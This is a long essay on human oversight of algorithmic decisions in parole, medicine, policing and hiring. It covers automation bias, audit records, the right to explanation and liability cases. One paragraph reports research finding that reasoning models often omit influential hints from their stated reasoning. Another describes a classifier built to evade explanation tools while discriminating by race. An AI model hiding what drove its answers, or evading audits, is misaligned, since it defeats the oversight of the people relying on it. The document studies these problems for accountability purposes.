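Overriding a tool more often does not reliably improve decisions. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Workers left sooner when they were hired by managers who overrode the test results more often.

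### The dispute over human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policy documents and argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. Many of the policies allow agencies to use a controversial tool if a person supervises it or makes the final decision. But people generally cannot do what these policies ask of them, so the requirement makes a flawed tool seem acceptable without making it safe, and it can shift blame to the reviewer. Green would require an agency to justify using the tool at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

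The evidence supports Green's view of what has to be proved and who has to prove it. It is less clear that people are generally unable to oversee algorithms, since the Wisconsin judge did better than the recommendation and the cardiologists usually caught the model's fabrications. Removing the reviewer would not fix a flawed tool, so Green's argument is a reason to reject such tools or test their oversight, not to let them run unsupervised.

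Others draw the opposite conclusion from human failures, arguing that people should sometimes leave the decision to a system that is more accurate. Some of the strongest evidence comes from Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose estimate of a 42% cut in jailing appeared earlier. New York courts assign cases to judges largely by chance, and some judges are stricter than others. The researchers started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, since their outcomes were known. They then simulated jailing those the algorithm rated riskiest, until as many were jailed as under a strict judge. The algorithm's selections produced better results than the strict judges' decisions. Judges had also released almost half of the 1% of defendants rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then missed court.

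This seems to conflict with the Wisconsin experiment, but the tools were very different. The New York algorithm was a complex model trained on local cases, and the researchers could set its threshold to match the judges' jailing rate. The Wisconsin tool used a simple score and a fixed, stricter formula. A court considering automation would need evidence about its own tool and threshold. It would also have to judge decisions mainly by missed court dates, although bail judges may legitimately care about other things.

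The case for leaving decisions to software is strongest for narrow medical tasks in which later tests show the correct answer and the software has outperformed both doctors working alone and doctors working with it. When a decision can deprive someone of their liberty, that person still has a right to a hearing, even if the hearing adds errors, for the reasons given in the previous section.

Defenders of human review reply that most experiments have tested a poor version of it, in which the system and the person each make the whole decision and the person then picks an answer. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive (*g* = 0.22), but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance. Pranav Rajpurkar, a professor of biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School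 whose team ran the study of 227 radiologists, also proposes dividing the work. Software would read the cases in which it is confident, and doctors would see its advice only when they are unsure. This is a form of deferral and needs the same calibration checks.

### Which remedies work

The usual advice for preventing automation bias is to have reviewers make their own judgment before they see the system's output. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this with 70 US doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who judged first scored 75% before seeing the software's analysis and 82% after, while those who saw the analysis first scored 85%. The trial was too small to reliably detect a 3-point difference, but its results don't support judging first. The doctors in the dermatology study also answered first, and many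 still abandoned correct answers after seeing the output.

Judging first also produces a record, so the deployer can see which decisions the system changed and whether it changed them for the better. But the system must not see the person's answer before producing its own. In a sample of cases from Everett and colleagues' trial, the software's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and only 3% of the time when the software had.

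Showing the system's uncertainty has had mixed results. Vaccaro and colleagues found that displaying confidence had no significant effect. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a benefit. Seventy-two doctors considered six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The signal was based on ratings by three other language models, so it gave the doctors a second opinion as well as a warning. The benefit might disappear if all the models tended to make the same errors.

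A system can also withhold low-confidence outputs. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this limited the damage from wrong advice but increased the number of missed cases. Reviewers may take a missing output to mean that nothing is wrong, so a deployer should test how they interpret it.

Explanations alone do little to help reviewers catch a model's errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, showed 457 clinicians predictions from a deliberately biased model, which cut the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Adding images that showed which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model recovered only about 2 of those points, which could be due to chance.

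Explanations may help more if people also find out whether each answer was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled, in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants this feedback. When people had explanations without feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When people had both explanations and feedback, the pair tended to do better (*g* = 0.3), though the uncertainty range included zero. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern.

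Feedback is also hardest to provide for the decisions where it matters most. A parole board never learns whether a prisoner it refused to release would have reoffended, whereas a radiologist can learn the result of a biopsy within days.

Planted test cases can supply some of the missing feedback. Airport security software already inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and staff learn at once whether they caught them. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) reports laboratory experiments in which short sessions with frequent targets and feedback helped people to keep finding rare targets afterwards. This evidence concerns visual search, and reviewers of AI recommendations may respond differently.

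As a way to measure review, planted errors have a better record, since Dratsch and colleagues and the ChatGPT trials relied on them. A deployer can do the same before launch:

1. Collect cases with known answers, and plant errors of the kinds the system makes. For parole, where the right decision is often unknowable, these can be factual errors, such as another prisoner's conviction in the file.
2. Mix them with correct outputs. Otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.
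3. Give reviewers their normal caseload and time, and make sure that no planted output can affect a real person.
4. Put the two measured rates into the formula for the final error rate, and compare the result with the system alone and the reviewer alone.

If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, the measured catch rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Measuring the rate of wrong overrides takes far more cases, because a small difference in that rate determines whether review helps. If reviewers overturn 3% of 1,000 correct outputs, the margin is about 1 point, which is barely precise enough when the break-even rate is 2.1%. A deployer that can't run such a test should set the system's limits as if no one will catch its errors.

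## Records, reasons and the right to challenge

When a reviewer misses an error, the person it harms may be able to spot it. A prisoner knows which appointments he attended, and a job applicant knows whether she holds the licence that her file says she lacks. But they can get the decision changed only if the organisation kept a record of it, can explain it, and has to answer to someone with the power to reverse it.

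### What each stage of accountability requires

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), divides the relationship between an actor, such as a parole board, and a forum, such as a court, into three stages. When an AI system played a part in a decision, the deployer has to supply something different at each stage:

| Stage | What the forum must be able to do | What the deployer must supply |
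|---|---|---|
| **Information** | Find out how the decision came about | A record made at the time |
| **Questioning** | Test whether the facts and the rule were right | An explanation, and a way to run the case again |
| **Judgment and consequences** | Change the outcome and prevent a repeat | The power to reverse the decision, and a way to find others affected by the same error |

Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential to accountability, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. The consequences need not be formal penalties, so an ombudsman who cannot punish an agency still counts as a forum if parliament may act on the findings. Publishing a model's code is not accountability by this definition, because nobody in particular has to examine it and the agency does not have to answer questions.

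*Designing for Accountable Agents* lists several remedies that can follow a judgment: correcting the decision, compensating the person, penalising those responsible, and changing procedures so that the error does not recur. A record of one case may be enough to correct that case, but to prevent a repeat, the deployer must also be able to search all its records for the same fault.

### The record of one decision

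Suppose a parole board uses a simple points-based tool. A prisoner gets 2 points for each appointment missed during earlier supervision, 3 for each earlier parole revocation, and 4 for a first arrest before the age of 18. A score of 6 to 11 is medium and 12 or more is high. One prisoner scores 8 + 3 + 4 = 15, and the board refuses parole. A usable record would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
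| **Inputs and their sources** | 4 missed appointments (supervision database); 1 revocation (court file); first arrest at 17 (police record) |
| **Version** | Scoring tool 2.3, data import software 1.8 |
| **Threshold** | High from 12 points |
| **Output** | 15 points, high |
| **What the board member saw** | The word "high", without the points or inputs |
| **What the board member did** | Opened the file for three minutes, then refused parole |
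| **Stated reason** | "High risk and poor compliance with supervision" |

The log should cover both the software's part in a decision and the human's. Busuioc argues that accountability requires examining how the output influenced the human decision, and notes that many systems used for high-stakes public decisions have no audit trail. Staff should be able to add entries to the log but not change old ones, because anyone who can edit it can hide a mistake.

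If the prisoner says he missed only two appointments, an investigator can replay the decision:

1. Run version 2.3 on the recorded inputs. It gives 15 again, so the software applied its own rule correctly.
2. Compare the inputs with the original documents. Hospital records show that the prisoner was an inpatient on two of the four dates, and the import software counted those absences as missed appointments.
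3. Run the tool again with two missed appointments. The score is 4 + 3 + 4 = 11, which is medium.
4. Compare the result with the board member's reason. Both parts of it relied on the wrong count, so the board should hear the case again.
5. Search for other prisoners with hospital stays that the import software handled in the same way, and rerun their scores.

The replay traces the fault to the data import. Neither the tool's developer nor the board member would have found this fault by checking their own work. The replay does not show whether a missed appointment should count for 2 points, which depends on the kinds of evidence discussed in earlier sections.

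### Language models and silent updates

A language model's output is harder to reproduce than the points tool's because it can vary from run to run. The record has to include the full prompt, any documents the software retrieved, the settings that control randomness, and the exact output. The investigator should then run the case many times. If the model recommends refusal in 97 of 100 runs, the original refusal was typical. If it does so in only 55, the prisoner could easily have had a different result, which is in itself a ground for complaint.

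A company that rents out a model may also update it without renaming it, or withdraw it, and the investigator then has to replay the case on a different system. Appeals can take long enough for this to matter. The New York State Board of Parole's *Administrative Appeal Decision* (2021) records that a prisoner named Adolfo Rodriguez appealed against a November 2020 decision and got it reversed ten months later. A lawsuit can take years. The deployer's contract should therefore specify a dated version of the model and require the provider to keep it available until the time for appeals has passed. A deployer that cannot get such a contract could run an openly available model on its own computers and keep a copy.

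### AI-drafted police reports

When software does not keep its output, investigators may be unable to tell whether a statement came from the software or the person using it. Draft One, which the police equipment company Axon released in 2024, uses a language model to draft police reports from body-camera audio. The officer edits and signs the report, and prosecutors and courts rely on it. Suppose the final report says a man reached for his waistband, while the recording suggests he said he was reaching for his wallet. If the draft was not kept, a defence lawyer cannot tell whether the officer added the movement from memory or missed the software's mistake.

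In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Draft One, Axon's AI tool for writing police reports, did not save its original drafts. It quoted an Axon manager as saying this was deliberate, to spare customers "disclosure headaches". A California law in force since January 2026 requires police to keep the first draft for as long as the final report, disclose the use of AI, and record who used the software and which recordings it worked from. Utah's 2025 law relies on disclosure and on the officer certifying that the report is accurate.

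California's rule is better because, given the experiments on automation bias, a signature is weak evidence that someone read the text closely. With the drafts, a police force can also measure how often officers sign them unchanged and check a sample against the recordings. Defence lawyers may make too much of trivial edits, but a court can judge whether an edit was trivial only if the draft still exists.

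### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

Some deployers want to keep their rule secret but still prove that they applied it to everyone. A *cryptographic commitment* makes this possible. It works like a sealed envelope that the public can hold but not open. The deployer combines a file with a random key and computes a short string:

*commitment* = *H*(*key*, *file*)

*H* is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse, so nobody can recover the file from the string. The deployer also cannot later find a different file and key that produce the same string. Without the random key, anyone could guess the decision by computing the strings for "granted" and "refused" and seeing which one matched.

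A parole board could use commitments as follows:

1. Before deciding any cases, it publishes a commitment to its scoring rule.
2. For each case, it publishes a commitment to the inputs and another to the outcome.
3. It adds a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets anyone verify a statement about hidden data without seeing the data. Here the statement is that the committed rule, applied to the committed inputs, gives the committed outcome.
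4. If a prisoner challenges the decision, a court can order the board to reveal the files and keys, and check that they match the published strings.

Without the proof in step 3, a dishonest board could commit to a meaningless file, and nobody would know until a court demanded to see it. The board could also prove facts about the rule itself, for example that changing a prisoner's recorded sex would not have changed the score.

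Researchers have designed similar systems for government secrets. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to court-ordered surveillance and reports that both run efficiently. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes public audits in which the records and the rules remain secret. Proofs are much harder to produce for a large neural network, because proving that the network produced an output takes far more computation than producing it.

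These methods protect well against favouritism and against changing a rule after the fact. They would not have helped the prisoner in the example, because the board did apply its rule, but to incorrect inputs. He also could not argue that a rule was unfair if he was never allowed to read it.

### Kinds of explanation

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, suggest that a useful explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a particular factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases led to different decisions. Because a plausible explanation can be false, an answer is worth having only if it is *faithful*, meaning that it describes how the system actually produced the output.

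A model that is simple enough to read, like the points tool, can be used to answer all three questions, and its explanation is faithful because it is the calculation itself. In predicting reoffending, such models can be as accurate as more complex ones, although deployers often assume they are less accurate. Busuioc cites work in which models with two or three inputs did as well as COMPAS, whose questionnaire has 137 items. Buijsman (2026) notes in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that studies have found no clear general trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Simple models suit tables of facts better than images, however, because a short list of points is not enough to read a mammogram.

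For models too complex to read, developers often use *feature attributions*, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output. A common method makes many slight changes to the inputs, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula is an approximation and can be badly wrong. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier, built with the Broward County data, that judged real defendants by race alone but ignored race on the artificial inputs that attribution methods create. LIME, a widely used method, named an irrelevant feature as the most important one. An auditor who suspects a developer of dishonesty therefore can't rely on attributions to expose such a model.

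A *counterfactual* explanation states what would have changed the result: with two fewer missed appointments, the prisoner's score would have been medium. Anyone with access to the model can verify this by running it, so a counterfactual is faithful to the model in what it states. But there are usually several to choose from. The score would also have been 11 if the prisoner's first arrest had come after his 18th birthday. A board that wanted to avoid an argument about using childhood arrests could give a true explanation that mentioned only the appointments.

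Language models can also write out their reasoning, but it may leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. A deployer can run the same test on its own system by adding an improper cue to some files, such as a note that the governor opposes release, and counting how often the note changes the recommendation but goes unmentioned in the reasoning. Written reasoning is still useful as a list of claims to check against the file.

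### Whether accuracy is enough

Some philosophers argue that a sufficiently reliable system needs no explanation. Doctors use treatments whose mechanisms they do not understand, and requiring an explainable model could harm patients if that model were less accurate. Buijsman replies that the people who act on the output can undo the benefit of accuracy, and cites an experiment in which recruiters did worse with a system that was 85% accurate than with one 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort.

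Buijsman would allow opaque systems in a supporting role, provided a person can explain the final decision without referring to the system. The aim is sensible, but people are also poor at describing why they decided something, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out. A board member influenced by a high score can easily find a respectable reason in the file afterwards. A board can test for this by randomising which files include the score, as suggested earlier. The stated reasons are incomplete if the score changes decisions but never appears in them.

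An opaque system is easier to justify in diagnosis than in parole. Later tests can expose a diagnostic error even if nobody can explain it, but when a parole board refuses to release a prisoner, the prisoner can dispute only the facts and the reasoning.

### Loomis and Rodríguez

American courts have allowed decisions to rest partly on reasoning that the person affected cannot see. In 2013 police in Wisconsin found Eric Loomis driving a car that someone had used in a shooting. He pleaded guilty to fleeing from an officer, and a judge who had seen a COMPAS report rating him as high risk sentenced him to six years in prison. The company that made COMPAS treated the weights behind its scores as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how it was calculated.

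The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, could check its 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, and could use other information to argue that the score was wrong. But it ruled that a score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely be supervised in the community. It also required COMPAS reports to carry warnings for judges that the weights were secret, that nobody had validated the tool in Wisconsin, that some studies had raised concerns about minority defendants, and that the tool needed regular updating. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

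The warnings are accurate but hard to use, because a judge who reads them still does not know how far to discount the score. The limit on the score's role is more substantial. Louisiana's parole rule does what the Wisconsin court warned against, although the ruling concerned sentencing and does not bind Louisiana.

The case of Glenn Rodríguez shows why checking the inputs may not be enough. New York parole commissioners must consider COMPAS scores among other factors, according to the Vera Institute's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*. In 2017, the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler wrote in the New York Times that the board had refused Rodríguez parole the year before because of a high score, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. He found an error in one of the answers used to calculate the score. Because he did not know how the answers were weighted, he could not show how much the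 error mattered, and nobody corrected it. He went back to the board with the same faulty score and won parole.

An official could have settled his complaint without publishing the COMPAS formula, by entering the corrected answer, running the software again and telling him the new score. A right to such a rerun would cost a provider almost nothing and reveal very little of its formula, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to refuse one.

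Prisoners may find it easier to challenge the parole board than their COMPAS score. Since 2017, New York's rules have required the board to give an individual reason when it refuses parole despite a favourable score. Adolfo Rodriguez appealed successfully, arguing that the board had ignored or departed from his COMPAS results. In another 2021 case, the New York Supreme Court (2021) granted the petition of a prisoner named Efrain Rodriguez after considering COMPAS and whether the board's reasons were detailed enough. Human decision-making can also be secret. New York Focus' *Demystifying the New York Parole Board’s Murky Decisions* (2023) reported that the state had fought for more than five years to withhold the board's sample decisions and wording, which could help prisoners prepare their cases.

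### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

European law gives people a stronger right to an explanation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone subject to a significant decision made solely by automated means can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In most cases they can also contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. Companies could try to avoid these duties by having one firm calculate a score and another make the decision.

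The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), closed much of this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the decisions. The lender could not have explained the score either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

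The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores job applicants for employers who nearly always follow its ranking. An employer that claims its recruiters make the decisions would need records of how often and why they depart from the ranking. The ruling has less effect on policing and criminal justice, where separate EU rules generally apply instead of the GDPR.

In 2025 the CJEU explained what information a company must give a person about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The information she then received suggested that her credit was good. The court ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account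 of every step satisfies this duty. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result.

That is a counterfactual, and the company would choose which counterfactual to give. National courts should therefore ask for the changes that matter most to the person, including any that involve a questionable factor. People can also use the words "actually applied" to argue against explanations that only approximate the model.

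The court held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. This is better than the arrangement in *Loomis* because someone independent of the company examines the secret.

### Gaming and the cost of explanations

Besides trade secrecy, the main argument for withholding a rule is that people will game it. The risk depends on the input. Prisoners cannot change their age at first arrest, and if they attend more appointments to improve their score, they are doing what the state wants. But job applicants can add keywords to a CV without becoming better at the job. A deployer can therefore publish the inputs that people cannot change, or can change only by improving, and disclose the easily faked ones only to a court or auditor. If most of a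 tool's accuracy depends on inputs that people can fake, the deployer has reason to doubt the tool as well as to keep it secret.

Explanations also take time. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that a duty to explain usually arises when a decision affects someone else, when knowing about an error would be useful, and when there is some reason to suspect one. The last condition fits automated decisions badly, because a rejected applicant who receives no reasons has little basis for suspecting an error and may not even know that software was involved. When the decision can deprive someone of their liberty or livelihood, the deployer should send the main reasons and the inputs with the refusal.

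### Do people use their rights?

Few people challenge decisions, even when they have a good chance of winning. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance plans mainly for older Americans, sometimes refuse to approve treatment in advance. The health policy organisation KFF found that patients appealed about 12% of these refusals in 2023, and that insurers wholly or partly reversed 82% of the appealed refusals. Software did not make all these decisions, but the figures show that a low number of complaints is weak evidence that decisions are sound.

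Of 1,000 such refusals, patients would appeal 117 and win 96 of those appeals. The other 883 refusals were probably sounder on average, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But even if only 20% of them were wrong, about 177 bad refusals would stand, almost twice as many as the appeals corrected. A deployer should therefore have an independent reviewer check a random sample of unchallenged refusals. This protects people who are too ill, busy or discouraged to complain, and it lets the deployer estimate an error rate, which can't be done from appeals alone.

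Most of these arrangements can be tested before launch:

1. Give an outsider the records of 50 decisions from a trial and ask them to reproduce each output. Count the failures and find out what was missing.
2. Put a factual error into some practice files, and send the resulting notices to volunteers similar to the people the system will judge. Count how many find the error and manage to report it.
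3. Measure how long staff take to correct the input, rerun the case and reverse the decision, and compare this with how quickly the harm occurs. A correction that takes ten months is little use to someone who needs treatment next week.
4. Ask the staff who hear appeals to overturn a decision in a practice case. If they need the provider's permission, or the software has no way to enter a different result, the right to challenge exists only on paper.

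## Who answers for a wrong decision

A successful appeal can give a prisoner a new hearing, but an appeal cannot help a patient who died because an alert never came. Someone has to compensate the patient's family, and someone has to prevent the error from happening again. These may be different people, and neither has to be the person who made the last mistake before the death.

### One missed alert

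Suppose a hospital's software alerts nurses when a patient's sepsis score reaches 6. The provider releases an update that gives the same patients lower scores, and mentions this deep in its release notes. The hospital installs the update and leaves the threshold at 6, so the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert falls from 60% to 35%. Three weeks later, a patient with early sepsis scores 5. A nurse caring for eight people notes a slightly fast pulse but takes no further action, and the patient dies.

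| | What they controlled | What would have prevented the death | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Provider** | The update and its test results | Holding back the update until the hospital had reset its threshold | Points to the release notes and a contract that disclaims liability |
| **Hospital** | The threshold and past patients' records | Rerunning last month's cases on the new version | Runs the investigation |
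| **Nurse** | The care of eight patients | Suspecting sepsis without an alert | Named in the patient's chart |

If the hospital treats 100 sepsis patients a month, the update causes 25 extra missed alerts a month. The nurse could have made up for one of them, while the provider or the hospital could have prevented all 25. But investigators who start with the patient's chart will reach the nurse first.

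### Blame on the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them out of practice.

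In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a human and a computer shared control. When both had made a mistake, participants blamed the human more than the computer.

The nearest human may still deserve part of the blame. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away from the road. Federal investigators gave her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent the inattention that automation tends to produce. Prosecutors did not charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

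### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that for certain errors nobody is to blame at all. Andreas Matthias made the argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004):

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee and control it.
2. A learning system's behaviour depends on its data, and its developers cannot predict every output.
3. The people who deploy and use the system cannot predict its outputs either.
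4. For some harms, therefore, nobody can fairly be held responsible.

One reply is that responsibility does not require control over each output. Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that commanders can be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does because they are in command of it. The same reasoning applies to the head of a hospital. Anyone who measured the sepsis software's sensitivity could predict roughly how many patients it would miss, though not which ones.

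In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four parts: culpability for a harm, the duty to explain it, the public accountability of officials and the duty to prevent future harm. A company can owe compensation or an explanation even if no individual was culpable. John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that a gap can sometimes be welcome because it spares people the moral burden of choices with no good answer. Sparing people that burden is a poor reason to leave a victim without compensation.

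Matthias is probably right about a few cases, in which everyone tested carefully and a harm occurred that nobody could have expected. Most responsibility gaps arise simply because nobody assigned the duties. For example, *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania that uses software to read chest X-rays where no radiologist is available. An early study there measured an AUC of 0.84, so errors were foreseeable. Yet patients do not learn that software read their X-ray, and they have no formal way to ask for a person to check it. A patient whom the software wrongly clears may go home and infect others. The health programme could have named someone to answer for such errors before it screened anyone.

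### Doctors and the makers of medical software

In a malpractice case, a patient normally has to prove that the doctor's care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor and caused an injury. Neither following the software's advice nor rejecting it is a complete defence. Two experiments suggest how American juries might judge that choice.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 US adults read about a patient who suffered harm after a treatment decision. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not improve participants' judgments of doctors in the same way.

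Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 adults about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. The table shows how many thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care:

| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
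| AI flagged it and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |
| The same, but jurors learned how often the AI's flags were wrong | 49% | 73% |

The participants read short descriptions individually, without expert witnesses or a jury's discussion. If real juries react similarly, radiologists will have a reason to order further tests whenever the software flags something, even if they are sure the flag is wrong. A hospital can reduce this pressure by recording the software's false alarm rate before launch, so that a court can see why a sensible radiologist sometimes overrules it.

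Patients who sue the software's maker in the United States face more obstacles. Courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, and a maker can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor. Federal law also blocks many claims over devices that passed the Food and Drug Administration's most demanding review, although most AI devices went through a less demanding one. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) found only 51 court decisions about physical injuries involving software, few of which concerned AI. It also warns that sales contracts may shift the maker's liability onto the hospital.

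The case for holding an AI system's provider liable is stronger when no doctor reviews the output. The maker of IDx-DR, the autonomous eye test, has accepted liability for its diagnostic errors, and Doctronic took out malpractice insurance for its prescribing software in Utah.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on whether a provider answers for its customers' decisions is about hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's software to collect and screen applications. He says every employer rejected him. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Another came from a company where he was already doing contract work, for a job whose requirements, he says, matched those of that work. He sued Workday in February 2023.

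Workday replied that it only sells software and that anti-discrimination law did not cover it. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal law prohibits discrimination by employers and defines "employer" to include an employer's "any agent". A company can become an agent when an employer hands over a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's software did this by recommending some candidates and rejecting others instead of mechanically applying the employer's criteria. In her view, it made no difference that software did the work instead of a person.

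Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who use it do not know. The employers have not discriminated intentionally, so if the law does not cover the vendor, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. Treating the vendor as an agent closes this gap. Lin rejected the separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that the company finds workers for employers.

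The judge also rejected the claim that Workday itself intended to discriminate. The case continues on a theory of *disparate impact*, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had backed Mobley, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). But in April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, so enforcement now depends more on private lawsuits.

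In May 2025, the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim against Workday. Judge Lin reasoned that they all shared the question of whether the software disadvantages older people, even if employers gave its output different weight. The standard of proof at this stage was low, and Workday could later ask her to break up the group.

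The case widened in 2026. In March, as HR Dive reported, Lin ruled that federal age discrimination law lets job applicants as well as employees bring disparate impact claims. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) describes a June ruling that California's law can apply to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Lin also kept a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment, but dismissed one about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. In September the plaintiffs asked to bring a class action. BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' figure for the system's scale, more than 356 million applications in 2024.

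Workday opposed the class on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people, that each employer chooses whether to switch the features on, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday also says applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

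The comparison between employers is weaker evidence than it sounds. People joined the lawsuit because employers had turned them down, so they would report rejections from both kinds of employer whether or not the software was biased. A better test would compare how often similarly qualified older and younger applicants advanced before and after an employer switched a feature on. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert has not analysed age either, because the data the company handed over do not include ages. An employer could avoid this dispute by recording which applications the software scored and checking results by age before launch, estimating ages from graduation dates if necessary.

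### Police and parole boards

People wrongly arrested by American police can sue under Section 1983, a federal civil rights statute. Officers have *qualified immunity*, which protects them from paying damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. This helps officers who use new technology, because few earlier cases involve it. A city has no such immunity, but under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) it is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. A lawyer suing a city therefore has to examine the police department's rules and training as well as the conduct of the officer who trusted a false match. Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams paid him $300,000 and changed the city's police rules.

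Parole board members generally have absolute immunity from damages for their decisions. A prisoner can challenge an unlawful procedure and win a new hearing, but not compensation from the members for the months lost. Louisiana's prisoners have even less recourse. State law automatically denied Calvin Alexander a hearing because of his score, so no board member made that decision, and legislators are immune from damages for passing a law.

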